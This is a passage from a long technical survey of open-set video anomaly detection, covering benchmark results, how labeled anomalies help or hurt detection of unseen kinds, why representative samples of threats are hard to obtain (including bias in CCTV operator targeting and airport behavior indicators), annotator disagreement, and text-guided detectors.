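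Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, state the problem formally. Let C be the set of all possible kinds of anomaly, and S the smaller set for which labeled examples exist. Researchers call the kinds in S "seen" and the rest "unseen". The training data contain many normal examples and a few anomalies from S. The task is to learn a score g(x) that is higher for anomalies of every kind in C than for normal events. This definition doesn't specify what makes an event an anomaly, so C could contain harmful events or merely odd ones.

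Three older approaches make different assumptions about events that were absent from training.

| Approach | Training data | Assumption about the unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Normal events and labeled anomalies | Every anomaly will belong to a labeled kind |
| Normal-only training | Normal events | Whatever differs from the normal footage is an anomaly |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Examples of several known classes | Whatever fits none of the classes is unfamiliar, harmful or not |
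| Open-set detection | Normal events and some kinds of anomaly | Other kinds of anomaly exist and should also score above normal events |

Out-of-distribution detection is the easiest to confuse with open-set anomaly detection. It is used in software that sorts things into classes, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and that should not give a confident answer when a horse appears. As Ding and colleagues explain, this software must still sort the familiar classes accurately, and its developers usually assume they have no true anomalies to train on. An open-set anomaly detector only has to separate anomalies from normal events.

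### Animated anomalies

Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues (2021), in *UBnormal*, built the first video benchmark for this problem. They used animation software to place virtual people and vehicles in 29 real backgrounds, partly because it would be unethical to hurt people just to film it. They defined seven normal activities, such as walking, sitting and talking on the phone, and divided 22 kinds of anomaly into separate lists:

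- **Training:** falling, dancing, crawling, stumbling, walking injured and running injured
- **Validation (footage for tuning a detector):** fighting, stealing, sleeping and turning in a circle
- **Testing:** running, jumping, shuffling, lying down, having a seizure, walking drunk, jaywalking, driving outside the lane, car crashes, accidents involving people and cars, fire and smoke

The researchers added the labeled anomalies from the training list to the training data of a detector that usually learns from normal events and artificial anomalies. Its AUC rose from 58.5% to 68.2% on the validation footage, but only from 59.3% to 61.3% on the test footage. Both sets contain only kinds of anomaly missing from the training list, so the benefit of the labels depended heavily on which unseen kinds appeared. One likely reason is that the training and validation anomalies all involve people's movements,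 while the test anomalies include fires and car crashes.

The best model on the test footage was a general action-recognition network trained to separate normal from abnormal actions. It scored 86.1% on the validation footage and 68.5% on the test footage. Acsintoae and colleagues give no score for the kinds of anomaly seen in training, so their results do not show how much performance drops on unseen kinds.

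### Artificial anomalies from the edge of normal

Zhu, Bao and Yu (2022), in *Towards Open Set Video Anomaly Detection*, start with normal videos and anomalous videos of a few kinds, labeled only as whole videos. Since they have no examples of the unseen kinds, they generate substitutes:

1. They train a classifier on the labeled videos. From each anomalous video, it keeps only the clips that it scores as anomalous with strong supporting evidence, because most of the video may be normal.
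2. They fit a density model to the features of the normal clips.
3. They draw artificial clips from that model, in the form of features rather than pictures, and keep only those with a density at or below a threshold ε.
4. They retrain the classifier with these artificial clips as additional anomalies.

The test in step 3 has the same form as Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly, p⁺(x) ≤ τ. Seen harms enter training through labels, but unseen ones enter as rare events. The detector therefore still relies on the rarity definition, even though a classifier produces its final scores. Zhu, Bao and Yu do not use the density model for these scores, because it misses anomalies that look like normal events.

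To create unseen kinds of anomaly, they removed some kinds from the training data of two existing collections, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. UCF-Crime has 13 kinds of event. XD-Violence contains films, online videos and camera footage, and covers abuse, riots, shootings, fights, car accidents and explosions. For XD-Violence they report average precision, roughly the share of flagged frames that are truly anomalous, averaged over possible thresholds.

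| Training labels | XD-Violence (average precision) | UCF-Crime (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None (best older normal-only detector) | 30.8% | 70.5% |
| One kind | 45.7% | 76.7% |
| Four kinds (XD-Violence) or nine (UCF-Crime) | 69.6% | 80.1% |

The test footage contains both seen and unseen kinds of anomaly, so some of the improvement comes from more of the test anomalies being familiar. Even so, on UCF-Crime, labels for one kind out of 13 did nearly as well as labels for nine. Zhu, Bao and Yu found this surprising, and suggest that kinds such as abuse, assault and vandalism resemble one another.

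*Open-Vocabulary Video Anomaly Detection* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports separate scores for seen and unseen kinds of anomaly. On UCF-Crime, the detector's AUC was 93.8% for seen kinds and 88.2% for unseen ones. Four earlier detectors that Wu and colleagues retrained scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on unseen kinds than on seen ones. On XD-Violence, average precision was higher for unseen kinds (76.0%) than for seen ones (57.1%). But average precision also depends on how much of the footage is anomalous, so this difference does not show that unseen kinds are easier to find.

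The researchers had some idea of these unseen kinds in advance. They gave a language model the names of potential new categories, had it write short scene descriptions, and used image and video generators to turn those into training material. Even so, on XD-Violence, the detector identified the correct category for only 31% of anomalous videos of unseen kinds, compared with 89% for seen kinds. A guard alerted to a new kind of event would often get the wrong description of it.

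### Tests on unseen kinds alone

Ding and colleagues worked with still images of industrial defects, medical conditions and the surface of Mars. Their detector receives normal images and either one or ten labeled anomalies. It adds up three anomaly scores and subtracts a score for looking normal overall. The first anomaly score measures how closely an image resembles the labeled anomalies. The second measures how closely it resembles artificial anomalies, usually made by pasting part of a normal image elsewhere with altered colors. The third depends on how the image's features differ from the average of a few normal images.

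In the easier test, the labeled examples could come from any kind of anomaly. In the harder one, they all came from a single kind, which the researchers removed from the test images so that only unseen kinds remained. The table gives the AUC with ten labeled examples, along with results for a more recent method from *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026).

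| Images | Kinds of anomaly | Easier test, 2022 | Unseen only, 2022 | Unseen only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 5 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| Metal nuts | 4 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| Woven fabric | 12 | 89.3% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| Solar cells | 2 | 84.5% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| Mars surface | 11 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 81.5% |
| Digestive tract | 4 | 83.4% | 84.4% | 87.3% |

The 2022 detector lost about 15 points on the Mars images and 16 on the fabric, the two collections with the most kinds of anomaly. It lost almost nothing on carpet and gained slightly on the medical images. The newer method recovered much of the loss, which is real progress on this test. But none of these images shows people, and normal behavior on a street is less clearly defined than a perfect metal nut.

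Other recent work combines normal and anomalous examples in similar ways. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) checks the shapes of industrial parts by measuring their distances to two stored collections, one of normal examples and one of real and artificial defects. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), which studies anomalies in networks of connected records, argues that labels are limited because a detector trained on one kind of anomaly can recognize an unseen kind "only as a departure from normality".

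Open-set research on video remains limited. Gao and colleagues found that general vision–language models were gradually replacing it, used either without extra training or after training to follow instructions. Some newer detectors accept a written definition of anomaly, but *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) found that a detector can detect anomalies well without using that definition.

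### The first delivery robot

Zhu, Bao and Yu's experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that their method "can detect any type of seen and unseen anomalies in an open world". All 13 kinds of anomaly in UCF-Crime come from one list that Sultani and colleagues drew up. A detector that learns from nine of them and finds the other four has shown only that it can transfer from some harms on that list to others.

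The tests also leave out new harmless acts. In UBnormal, the same seven activities count as normal in every scene, so every unfamiliar act in the test footage counts as an anomaly. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar, including someone running or jumping, would get a perfect score.

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a sidewalk for the first time. It is slow, stays to one side and harms nobody. How a detector scores it depends on the training:

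- **Normal-only.** The normality model contains no small wheeled machine, so the robot gets a high score on every trip until someone adds it to the normal footage. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) notes that such detectors struggle with unseen normal patterns in general.
- **Closed-set.** The classifier has learned a boundary between listed harms and normal footage, and the robot could fall on either side. If its features resemble those of a stroller, it will probably pass as normal. If they resemble those of a car driving onto the sidewalk, it may cause an alert. A low score would be correct, but only by luck.
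- **Out-of-distribution.** The software reports that the robot fits none of its known classes. This is correct, since unfamiliarity is all it is supposed to detect, but a guard still has to decide whether the robot matters.
- **Open-set.** The robot lies where normal events have low density, and that is where Zhu, Bao and Yu's artificial anomalies come from. Training has taught the classifier to give such events high scores. In Ding and colleagues' detector, the comparison with normal images would probably raise the score too. Preparing for unseen harms can therefore make a false alarm more likely than it was with closed-set training.

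Suppose a thief builds a remote-controlled cart to snatch bags, and its features are as far from the normal examples, and from each labeled harm, as the delivery robot's are. A detector that scores events only by those distances must give the cart and the robot the same score. In the earlier formula, f(x) is close to zero for both. They differ in q(x), but the labels provide little information about q(x) this far from any labeled harm.

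Adding delivery robots to a benchmark might not reveal the problem. Suppose robots appear in 1% of the harmless frames, and a detector scores them the same as new harms and all other harmless frames lower. With ties counted as half, its AUC would be 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5%. If new harms appeared in one frame in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 flagged frames would show a robot. A better test would compare new harms only with new harmless acts.

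### When labels help and when they hurt

The best reply to this criticism is that labeled examples of one kind of violence also provide information about others, because fights, assaults and riots share visible features, such as people striking one another or falling. The UCF-Crime results fit this explanation and suggest that *No Need For Real Anomaly* goes too far when it claims that detectors trained on labeled videos can recognize only the kinds of anomaly they were trained on. For a city worried mainly about violence, a detector trained on assaults that also recognizes riots is more useful than one that only finds unusual movement.

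Wu and colleagues also found some transfer between collections. Their detector reached an AUC of 82.4% on UCF-Crime's surveillance footage after training only on XD-Violence, compared with 86.1% after training on UCF-Crime itself. The two collections share some kinds of event, so this partly tests whether a detector trained on certain kinds of harm can recognize them in footage from another collection.

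Labels can make unseen kinds of anomaly harder to detect. On Ding and colleagues' Mars images, an earlier detector called DevNet had an AUC of 58.8% for unseen kinds after training with ten labeled anomalies, while a detector trained only on normal images reached 64.4%. DevNet also did worse on the solar cells, but it scored higher on the other four collections, including by more than 40 points on the medical images. The two detectors use different networks, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

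Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They trained closely matched detectors with and without labels for one kind of anomaly, and set the thresholds to allow the same rate of false alarms. Then, for each kind of anomaly, they measured recall, the share that each detector caught.

In one experiment, the normal data were pictures of tops and the labeled anomalies were shirts, which look similar. The labels greatly improved recall for other similar clothes, such as pullovers, but recall for dissimilar items, such as boots, stayed about the same or fell significantly. The effect was larger in a dataset of misused radio signals. Labels for one kind of misuse raised recall for that kind and a similar kind from almost zero to over 93%, while recall for two other kinds dropped by more than 50%.

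The result was different when the labeled anomalies looked nothing like the normal data. With sneakers as the labeled anomaly, recall rose to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little for other clothes. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to labeled anomalies that are close to normal changing the scoring more, which affects unseen kinds unevenly. Using shirts and sneakers together improved recall for most kinds, but recall for trousers still fell in all three mixtures they tried.

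*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar loss with colored handwritten digits. A classifier had an AUC of 98% when trained against a broad set of unrelated images, but only 75% when trained on a subset of the real anomalies instead. In one version, the labeled examples were blue, and the study's explanations of the classifier's decisions made sense for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight.

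None of these paired experiments used surveillance video, but they suggest that labels carry the most risk when the labeled anomalies look much like normal data, as shirts look like tops. Shoplifting often looks much like shopping, so labels for it may greatly improve the detection of similar thefts while making the detector worse at noticing a fire or a customer who collapses. A shop that adds such labels should test the detector on each of the other harms separately and compare the results with those of the version without the labels.

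## Why is there no labeled sample of threats to train on?

To test a detector on each kind of harm, a shop needs labeled footage of that harm, and few shops have it. People who call such data scarce may mean that there are few labeled examples of harm, or that nobody can obtain a representative sample, in which each kind of harm looks the way it does in reality and appears as often. More filming would solve the shortage, but it would not make the examples representative.

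Suppose one in a million people who pass a camera is harmed. On the campus walkway described earlier, where about 31,675 people passed in a day, one camera would take almost nine years to record 100 cases. A hundred such cameras would take about a month, which is expensive but possible. Finding the 100 cases in some 76,000 hours of video is harder, because the people searching will mostly find the obvious ones.

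Let s(x) be the chance that a harmful event that looks like x ends up in the labeled collection. The density of harmful events in the collection is then proportional to s(x)q(x), where q(x) is the threat distribution. Suppose a district has 1,000 thefts a year, of which 900 are pickpocketings and 100 are bag snatchings. If people notice and save footage of 2% of the pickpocketings and 80% of the snatchings, the collection contains 18 pickpocketings and 80 snatchings. Pickpocketing makes up 90% of the thefts but only 18% of the collection. Ten years of footage would contain ten times as many cases, but pickpocketing would still make up 18% of them.

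A developer who knew both percentages could correct for them, but calculating that people notice only 2% of pickpocketing requires knowing how many cases they missed. The same collection could come from a district with 36 cases of pickpocketing, half of them noticed, and 80 snatches, all noticed. Surveys of victims might help estimate the totals, but they would not show how the unnoticed thefts looked on camera.

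### Rare harms of many kinds

Zhu and colleagues say that anomalies are hard to collect and label because they are rare and diverse. Their collection has 720 videos and covers 55 types of anomaly. Even if all 720 videos contained an anomaly, there would be an average of only about 13 per type to cover day and night, rain and sun, and different distances from the camera.

The most serious harms are rarer still. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined a program in which airport officers watch passengers for suspicious behavior. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at the 176 participating airports in two years. The government commissioned a study to find out whether the program worked. Presumably because there were too few attackers to study, it counted passengers as "high-risk" if, for example, they carried fraudulent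 documents. But someone who travels on a forged passport may have no wish to harm anyone on the plane, so finding such people is weak evidence that the program can find attackers.

### Intent does not show on camera

Many harmful acts look the same as harmless ones until late in the event, or throughout. Norris and Armstrong, in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, describe a two-year study of British control rooms for closed-circuit television (CCTV). In one case, an operator saw a man crouching by a bicycle rack and fiddling with a bike, and zoomed in to check whether he was looking around or forcing something. The man took a rear lamp out of his pocket, fitted it and rode away. In another, operators watched a man carry a bag into a clothes shop and kept a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods, but he turned out to work there.

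Annotators have the same difficulty with recorded footage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a person who takes a T-shirt away in a shop. The person could be a shoplifter or an employee doing routine work, and an annotator who doesn't know who the staff are can hardly tell which.

The correct label therefore has to come from outside the video, perhaps from a staff list or the till records. Even with that label, software that analyzes only the video could not tell identical movements apart.

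### Harm depends on the rules

The correct label for some acts depends on laws and local rules. Norris and Armstrong's *The suspicious eye*, a shorter account of the same research, lists drunks, beggars, homeless people and street traders among the people whom operators watched intensively. It attributes this scrutiny less to crime than to the commercial image of city centers. Street trading might be an offense in one town and legal in the next, or legal only on market days. A clip of a trader would need a different label in each case, so a sample labeled under one town's rules is partly wrong for a town with different rules.

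Residents of a single town may not agree either. *The drivers of perceptions of anti-social behaviour report*, published by Britain's Home Office, proposes that perceptions of antisocial behavior are a matter of interpretation and often don't match objective measures. Such disagreement matters less for assault or arson, which are crimes almost everywhere, than for loitering, drinking or noise.

### What people notice and police

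A harm enters the records only if someone notices it and treats it as a harm. In one of the cities Norris and Armstrong studied, the police liaison officer told them that the cameras were not for catching traffic offenders or vehicle tax evaders. Enforcing those laws would have spoiled the "feel-good" effect the cameras were supposed to have on shoppers. A developer who collected incidents from that control room would find few dangerous drivers, however many were on the streets.

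At another site, the police officer who set up the system told operators to give priority to black youths and to drug dealing and street robbery. The operators focused on one junction with a row of bus stops and hardly monitored most of the other cameras. Their records would make crime look concentrated at that junction even if it was spread along the whole street.

Some harms go unrecorded even when people are watching. One night, operators and police officers watched a couple argue for 25 minutes. The man hit the woman in the upper chest, hard enough to make her stumble, and nobody intervened. Norris and Armstrong note that lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs did lead to arrests. If a developer used arrests as labels, this assault would go into the training data as normal footage.

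Norris and Armstrong quote other criminologists who call the convicted population "a police construction", because it depends on whom the police suspect. They also point to surveys in which people report their own offenses. These surveys show offending spread much more evenly across the population than official statistics do. People may forget or lie in their answers, but the results do not depend on whom the police chose to watch.

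### People who plan harm can adapt

People who plan a crime have a reason to change their behavior once they know what triggers an alert. Any labeled sample shows how offenders behaved before they knew about the detector. Once they know, the threat distribution depends partly on the detector, so there is no fixed distribution to sample from. This is a better reason than rarity to think that a representative sample is impossible even in principle.

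It is hard to measure how often people adapt, because those who succeed leave no recorded case. Guessing that someone has adapted can cause false alarms. Norris and Armstrong found that operators regarded hats and hoods as attempts to hide from the cameras. One operator followed a couple on camera at about 3 a.m. on a bitterly cold night because the man had his hood up. The couple walked to the railway station, looked at a timetable and walked back.

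Adaptation also matters much less for some harms, such as drunken fights and accidents. These are mostly unplanned, so the people involved are unlikely to have considered the detector.

### Privacy and secrecy

Even when a camera has recorded a harm and someone has noticed it, researchers may not be able to use the footage. Data-protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union restricts what organizations may do with video of identifiable people. For *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson obtained ten clips of real crimes with the help of Nottingham City Council. The council's rules required them to blur any face that took up more than a certain share of the screen. They also blurred the times and dates.

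Some developers reduce each person to a moving skeleton of joints, which Zhu and colleagues say addresses privacy concerns. But a skeleton doesn't show what the person is holding, so someone with a knife may look the same as someone with a phone.

Security agencies, by contrast, withhold data that the government considers sensitive. For example, the public version of GAO's 2013 report omits the specific behaviors that airport officers look for and some results of the study that tested them. Publishing these behaviors could help an attacker avoid them, but keeping them secret prevents most outside researchers from testing them.

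### Internet clips, acted scenes and simulation

Researchers use three main substitutes for a representative sample. The numbers of videos come from Liu, Li and colleagues.

| Substitute | Examples, with number of videos | What determines the mix of events |
|---|---|---|
| Clips from the internet or films | UCF-Crime (1,900), XD-Violence (4,754), Zhu and colleagues' dataset (720) | What people upload or film, and what researchers search for |
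| Acted scenes | CUHK Avenue (35), NWPU Campus (547) | What researchers ask people to perform |
| Simulation | UBnormal (543) | What researchers animate |

In all three, the mix of events reflects somebody's choices, so the share of videos that show a robbery does not indicate how often robberies happen. Collecting more videos would not fix this, because internet clips would still reflect what people upload and acted scenes would still reflect what researchers request.

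The substitutes are also poor evidence of how harms look before they happen. Someone who uploads a clip of a fight has little reason to include the minutes before it. An actor staging a theft approaches the bag as he imagines a thief would. Animators have to imagine both the approach and the theft.

Each substitute has further weaknesses. Liu, Li and colleagues note that acted collections are small and lack severe events such as explosions. They add that animated video differs considerably from real footage. Zhu and colleagues write that game engines can produce precisely labeled anomalies in many settings, but conclude that developers still need good real data.

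Internet clips also seldom show the same place on both a normal day and a bad one. A collection might include a van exploding at a gas station but no video of the same van filling up there and driving away. A detector trained on it could learn to treat gas stations as anomalous.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested this with ShanghaiTech, a collection of videos from 13 scenes, each with both normal and anomalous events. They trained a detector on only normal videos from six scenes and only anomalous videos from four others. On the three remaining scenes, its AUC was 94.6%. They then tested it on anomalous videos from the first six scenes and normal videos from the other four. Because the detector had learned to recognize the places, its AUC fell to 16.4%, far worse than guessing, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 44%.

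The switch was deliberately extreme, and few real sites would reduce a detector's performance as much. But Liu, Li and colleagues also took frames from anomalous training videos in two internet collections and used a video generator to create harmless events in the same settings. Existing detectors raised many false alarms on these too. A shop whose layout resembles one in a robbery clip could get such false alarms every day.

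### Can observers predict a crime?

Even if cameras don't record intent, people might be able to infer it. An annotator who can watch a whole video may see the crime itself, and then doesn't need to predict anything. Prediction matters for labeling the moments before a crime, which a detector would need to recognize to give early warning, and for labeling footage that ends before the outcome is clear.

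In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 scenes from British cities to 50 professional observers and 50 people without experience. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 were similar but led to no crime, and 64 were neutral. Using a six-point scale, the observers could distinguish the scenes that led to crime from the similar and neutral ones. Gestures and body position were especially informative.

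The professionals did no better than the novices. According to Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, CCTV operators classified 69.5% of the crime scenes and their matches correctly, while students classified 72% correctly. Troscianko and colleagues caution that most of the professionals were men. A second experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task. If they are, the difference in sex could have hidden a benefit of experience.

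Grant and Williams (2011) got weaker results in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*. They showed 12 CCTV operators and 12 novices 24 short clips, half of which led to an antisocial act. The operators were right 55.5% of the time and the novices 46.5%. Jarrett (2010) explains in *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* that the operators did no better than guessing and that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the operators.

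Grant and Williams also tracked the observers' eyes. Observers predicted more accurately when they looked at the faces or heads of people who were alone and at the bodies of people who were interacting. Accurate observers were also better at working out who was with whom. A face-blurring rule like Nottingham's could therefore remove one of the cues that help people predict a crime.

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that earlier experiments had hidden the benefit of experience. Troscianko and colleagues had left the last frame of each clip on the screen, which gave novices time to find a clue that an expert would have noticed at once. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson showed 30 police officers and 30 members of the public ten clips that stopped just before a crime and ten matched clips that did not lead to one. The last frame stayed on the screen for three seconds for half the participants, while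 the screen went black for the rest.

Police officers were somewhat better than the public at telling the two kinds of clip apart when the screen went black, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.078). Police were also more likely to predict a crime, whether or not one followed, and this difference was clearer. They chose the right crime from four options 55.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the public. Experience may also affect how people reach a judgment. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, the psychologist Christina Howard suggests that operators do extra visual processing to reduce ambiguity before they decide.

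Overall, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's participants correctly predicted a crime in 73% of the crime clips and wrongly predicted one in 35% of the harmless clips. Where crime is rare, most of their alarms would be false, as with the shop detector described earlier. If one street scene in 1,000 led to a crime, only about one in 480 of their crime predictions would be right.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the experimenters chose harmless clips that resembled the crimes. If the false-alarm rate on ordinary scenes were 5%, about one in 70 labels would be right. A detector trained on such labels would mostly learn what looks suspicious to people.

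The experiments also tested only very short-term prediction. One of the Nottingham clips ends with a man pulling his arm back to throw a punch. None of these results shows that people can identify an attacker ten minutes before an attack.

### Whom operators chose to watch

Control room operators already produce a kind of label whenever they decide to follow someone. Norris and Armstrong observed 25 operators at three British sites for 592 hours between May 1995 and April 1996. They recorded 888 cases of targeted surveillance, in which an operator either watched a person or group for more than a minute or was asked to watch by someone outside the control room.

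Men made up 93% of the main targets, and teenagers 39%, although teenagers were less than 20% of the population. Black people were targeted one and a half to two and a half times as often as their share of the population would suggest. The men at the bicycle rack and in the clothes shop were both black.

These differences might have reflected behavior, so Norris and Armstrong recorded why operators watched each person. They counted a reason as crime-related if the operator had any explicit ground for suspicion, even a mistaken one. Crime-related reasons accounted for about 30% of the people watched, disorder for 22%, and "no obvious reason" for 36%. The share watched for no obvious reason varied greatly between groups.

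| Group | Watched for "no obvious reason" |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

Operators used clothing and posture to choose which young men to watch. They were suspicious of baseball caps, tracksuits and loose jackets, and of a certain way of walking, which some described as holding the head up and the back straight and others as shuffling with the head down. They also targeted people who looked lost or suddenly turned back. Running and loitering often drew their attention too, but rarely led them to discover a crime.

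In almost 600 hours, operators watched a woman to protect her only once, when she was using a cash machine, while 10% of the targeted surveillance of women was voyeuristic. Software trained to copy the operators' attention would treat the voyeuristic cases as examples of threat.

The nearly 900 cases led to 45 deployments of police or other staff and to arrests in 12 incidents. Teenagers were 39% of the targets but 18% of those arrested, and black people were 32% of the targets but 9% of those arrested. Norris and Armstrong conclude that the targeting was inefficient as well as discriminatory. The arrest percentages are a weak basis for comparison, since they could come from a group of only 11 people. Arrest counts also exclude any offense that police chose to ignore, and the study covers three sites in the 1990s. The evidence that many people were watched for no visible reason is much stronger,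 because it comes from hundreds of cases.

### Behavior indicators at airports

A fixed list of warning signs could make human judgments more consistent. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried this in the airport program that GAO reviewed. Officers looked for behavioral signs of stress, fear or deception and referred some passengers for extra screening. By 2012, the program employed about 3,000 officers and had cost about $900 million since 2007.

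GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from 60 years. In those studies, people who tried to detect deception from behavior did no better than chance or only slightly better, with an accuracy of 54% in GAO's summary. GAO also interviewed 25 officers at four airports, and 21 of them said some of the indicators were subjective. The rates at which officers referred passengers varied significantly between airports.

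The government's study had found that the officers identified more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. GAO considered this inconclusive because the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and could have treated them differently. Some airports also joined the study months after others, when the mix of passengers may have been different. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, disagreed with GAO's analysis of the indicators and rejected its recommendation to limit funding.

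TSA later revised the list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that 28 of the 36 revised indicators lacked valid evidence. GAO counted evidence as valid only if it was original research that met accepted standards and applied to the specific indicator. According to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, TSA had cited 178 documents in support, and GAO accepted three. The indicators included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. The lack of valid evidence for the 28 indicators does not show that they fail.

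Another report that year found that TSA had data on the effectiveness of baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but GAO found none for the behavior program. One likely reason is that testers can hide a dummy bomb in a suitcase to see whether a dog finds it, but they can't give a volunteer a real intention to blow up a plane. A volunteer who pretends may not show the same fear.

### Disagreement among annotators

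Video collections usually have only one set of labels, which hides how much people disagree. Liu, Li and colleagues had new annotators use the original criteria to mark when the anomaly occurred in every anomalous test video from three large collections. With the original labels, this gave four independent sets of labels for each collection. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also calculated the standard deviation of the marked times for each video.

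| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | Zhu and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Typical spread in start time | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Typical spread in end time | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |
| Typical spread in duration | 6.56 s | 5.39 s | 1.32 s |

Annotators usually agreed closely on when an anomaly began. They disagreed more about when it ended, such as whether to include the aftermath of a crash. Some marked only the most striking moments, while others marked the whole event. Such differences change a detector's measured accuracy, but they are not disagreements about what is dangerous.

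The disagreement about categories is more serious. Liu, Li and colleagues also had all the anomalous videos in UCF-Crime recategorized, and at least 30% of those originally labeled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary were relabeled as normal. Some of the original labels may be right, since the original annotators could have relied on a video's title or description. If so, a detector trained on them is learning to give high scores to footage in which a careful viewer sees nothing wrong.

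Liu, Li and colleagues propose calculating a detector's accuracy separately for each set of labels and averaging the results, which reduces the influence of any one annotator's habits. This does not help in the T-shirt example, because none of the four annotators knows who works in the shop.

### Harms that people can label

The argument so far applies poorly to harms such as fights, falls and fires, which an annotator can usually recognize without knowing what anyone intended. The agreement on start times fits this, as does the higher kappa for the mostly violent events in XD-Violence, although that dataset includes films, which may be easier to label because their directors want viewers to understand what is happening. Seven of the 12 incidents that led to arrests in Norris and Armstrong's study were fights, and only three involved theft.

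For a visible harm such as fighting, a developer can get a representative sample from a single place. Suppose annotators watch a full year of footage from a camera outside a nightclub and mark every fight they see. If they miss very few, the developer can learn how often fights happened there that year and what they looked like, including the minutes before each one, without relying on police records or internet uploads. No representative sample can exist for threats as a whole, because the same annotators could not mark pickpockets they failed to see or a kind of attack that nobody had yet tried.

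The nightclub sample may not suit a school or a railway station, where people fight for other reasons and stand at different distances from the camera. It may also go out of date if the club closes or the police start patrolling the street. A city could collect a new sample at each site, but one camera records 8,760 hours of continuous video a year, and someone has to watch it all or trust software to choose which parts to watch.

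Even visible harms have unclear cases. Norris and Armstrong describe operators watching a group of teenagers outside a shop for half an hour. The teenagers talked, flirted, danced and occasionally wrestled in fun, and harassed nobody. An annotator could label the wrestling as a fight. The label "fall" may be correct both for someone who trips and gets up and for someone who has had a stroke, but only the second needs an ambulance.

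Even when the fight itself is labeled reliably, the period before it is hard to label reliably. An annotator who knows that a punch came at 1:15 a.m. can mark the preceding ten minutes as dangerous, but those minutes may show two men talking, like dozens of other pairs outside the club. Training on that label would teach the detector to flag conversations. If the annotator marks only the last few seconds, when one man raises his fist, the label is far more reliable, but an alert at that point leaves the guard almost no time to intervene.

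## Can the definition be written in words?

A manager who cannot collect labeled footage of a harm may still be able to describe it. Several recent detectors accept a written description along with the video. Nightclub staff could type "people fighting" and hospital staff could type "a visitor without a mask", and neither would have to retrain the software. If this worked reliably, developers would not have to choose between the rarity definition and the threat definition, because each user would write their own definition.

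### The label as a function of two things

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, use masks as an example. A hospital may want alerts about people without masks during a flu outbreak but not at other times. The video looks the same in both periods, so the label must depend on something else. They write it as

y = F(v, z)

where v is the video, z is the definition and y is the label, anomalous or normal. Earlier detectors mostly predict y from v alone. Liu, Wu and colleagues include open-set detectors in this group, because those assume that an anomalous act never becomes normal later.

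Suppose the hospital requires masks only during a three-month outbreak. In footage from the whole year, a clip of a visitor without a mask is anomalous 25% of the time, so a detector that receives only the video can at best learn a probability of 0.25. The correct answer is 1 during the outbreak and 0 for the rest of the year, so the detector is always wrong. If the detector also receives the current definition, the correct answer for a given clip and definition never changes. Liu, Wu and colleagues call the original problem "concept drift", meaning that the relationship between videos and labels changes after training.

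Under the formula, the video and the definition together always determine the label. In the shop's T-shirt example, they don't, because a thief and an employee can look identical. The user could describe a visible act instead, but then many alerts may be for harmless behavior. In the invented day described earlier, a detector that perfectly followed the definition "walking close behind a stranger" would flag 1,500 people, 30 of them thieves.

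Rarity is also hard to put into words. If the definition is "anything unusual for this street", the label depends on what people normally do there, which a single clip does not show. Written definitions work best for acts that anyone could recognize from the clip alone.

### Two ways to use the text

LaGoVAD, the detector that Liu, Wu and colleagues built, takes a list of categories as its definition. Each category is either a name or a short description. The software works as follows:

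1. CLIP, an existing pair of networks that converts images and text into comparable sets of numbers, processes the frames and the definition.
2. Another network combines the two, so that the definition can affect how the model represents each moment of the video.
3. One output gives an anomaly score for each moment. A second output gives the probability of each category.

During training, the researchers vary the definition, sometimes using category names and sometimes descriptions of particular anomalies. They count a video as normal if the description does not belong to it, so a robbery video should get a low score when the description is of a car crash. This is supposed to teach the model to use the text.

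The approach needs many different anomalies, so the researchers collected 35,279 videos, of which 11,979 contain an anomaly. The 35 categories cover crime, traffic, animals, mishaps and industrial accidents. Anomalies take up much of a typical internet clip, so the training software also joins clips into longer videos where they take up a smaller share. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula avoids concept drift only in theory, and that in practice the result depends on the model.

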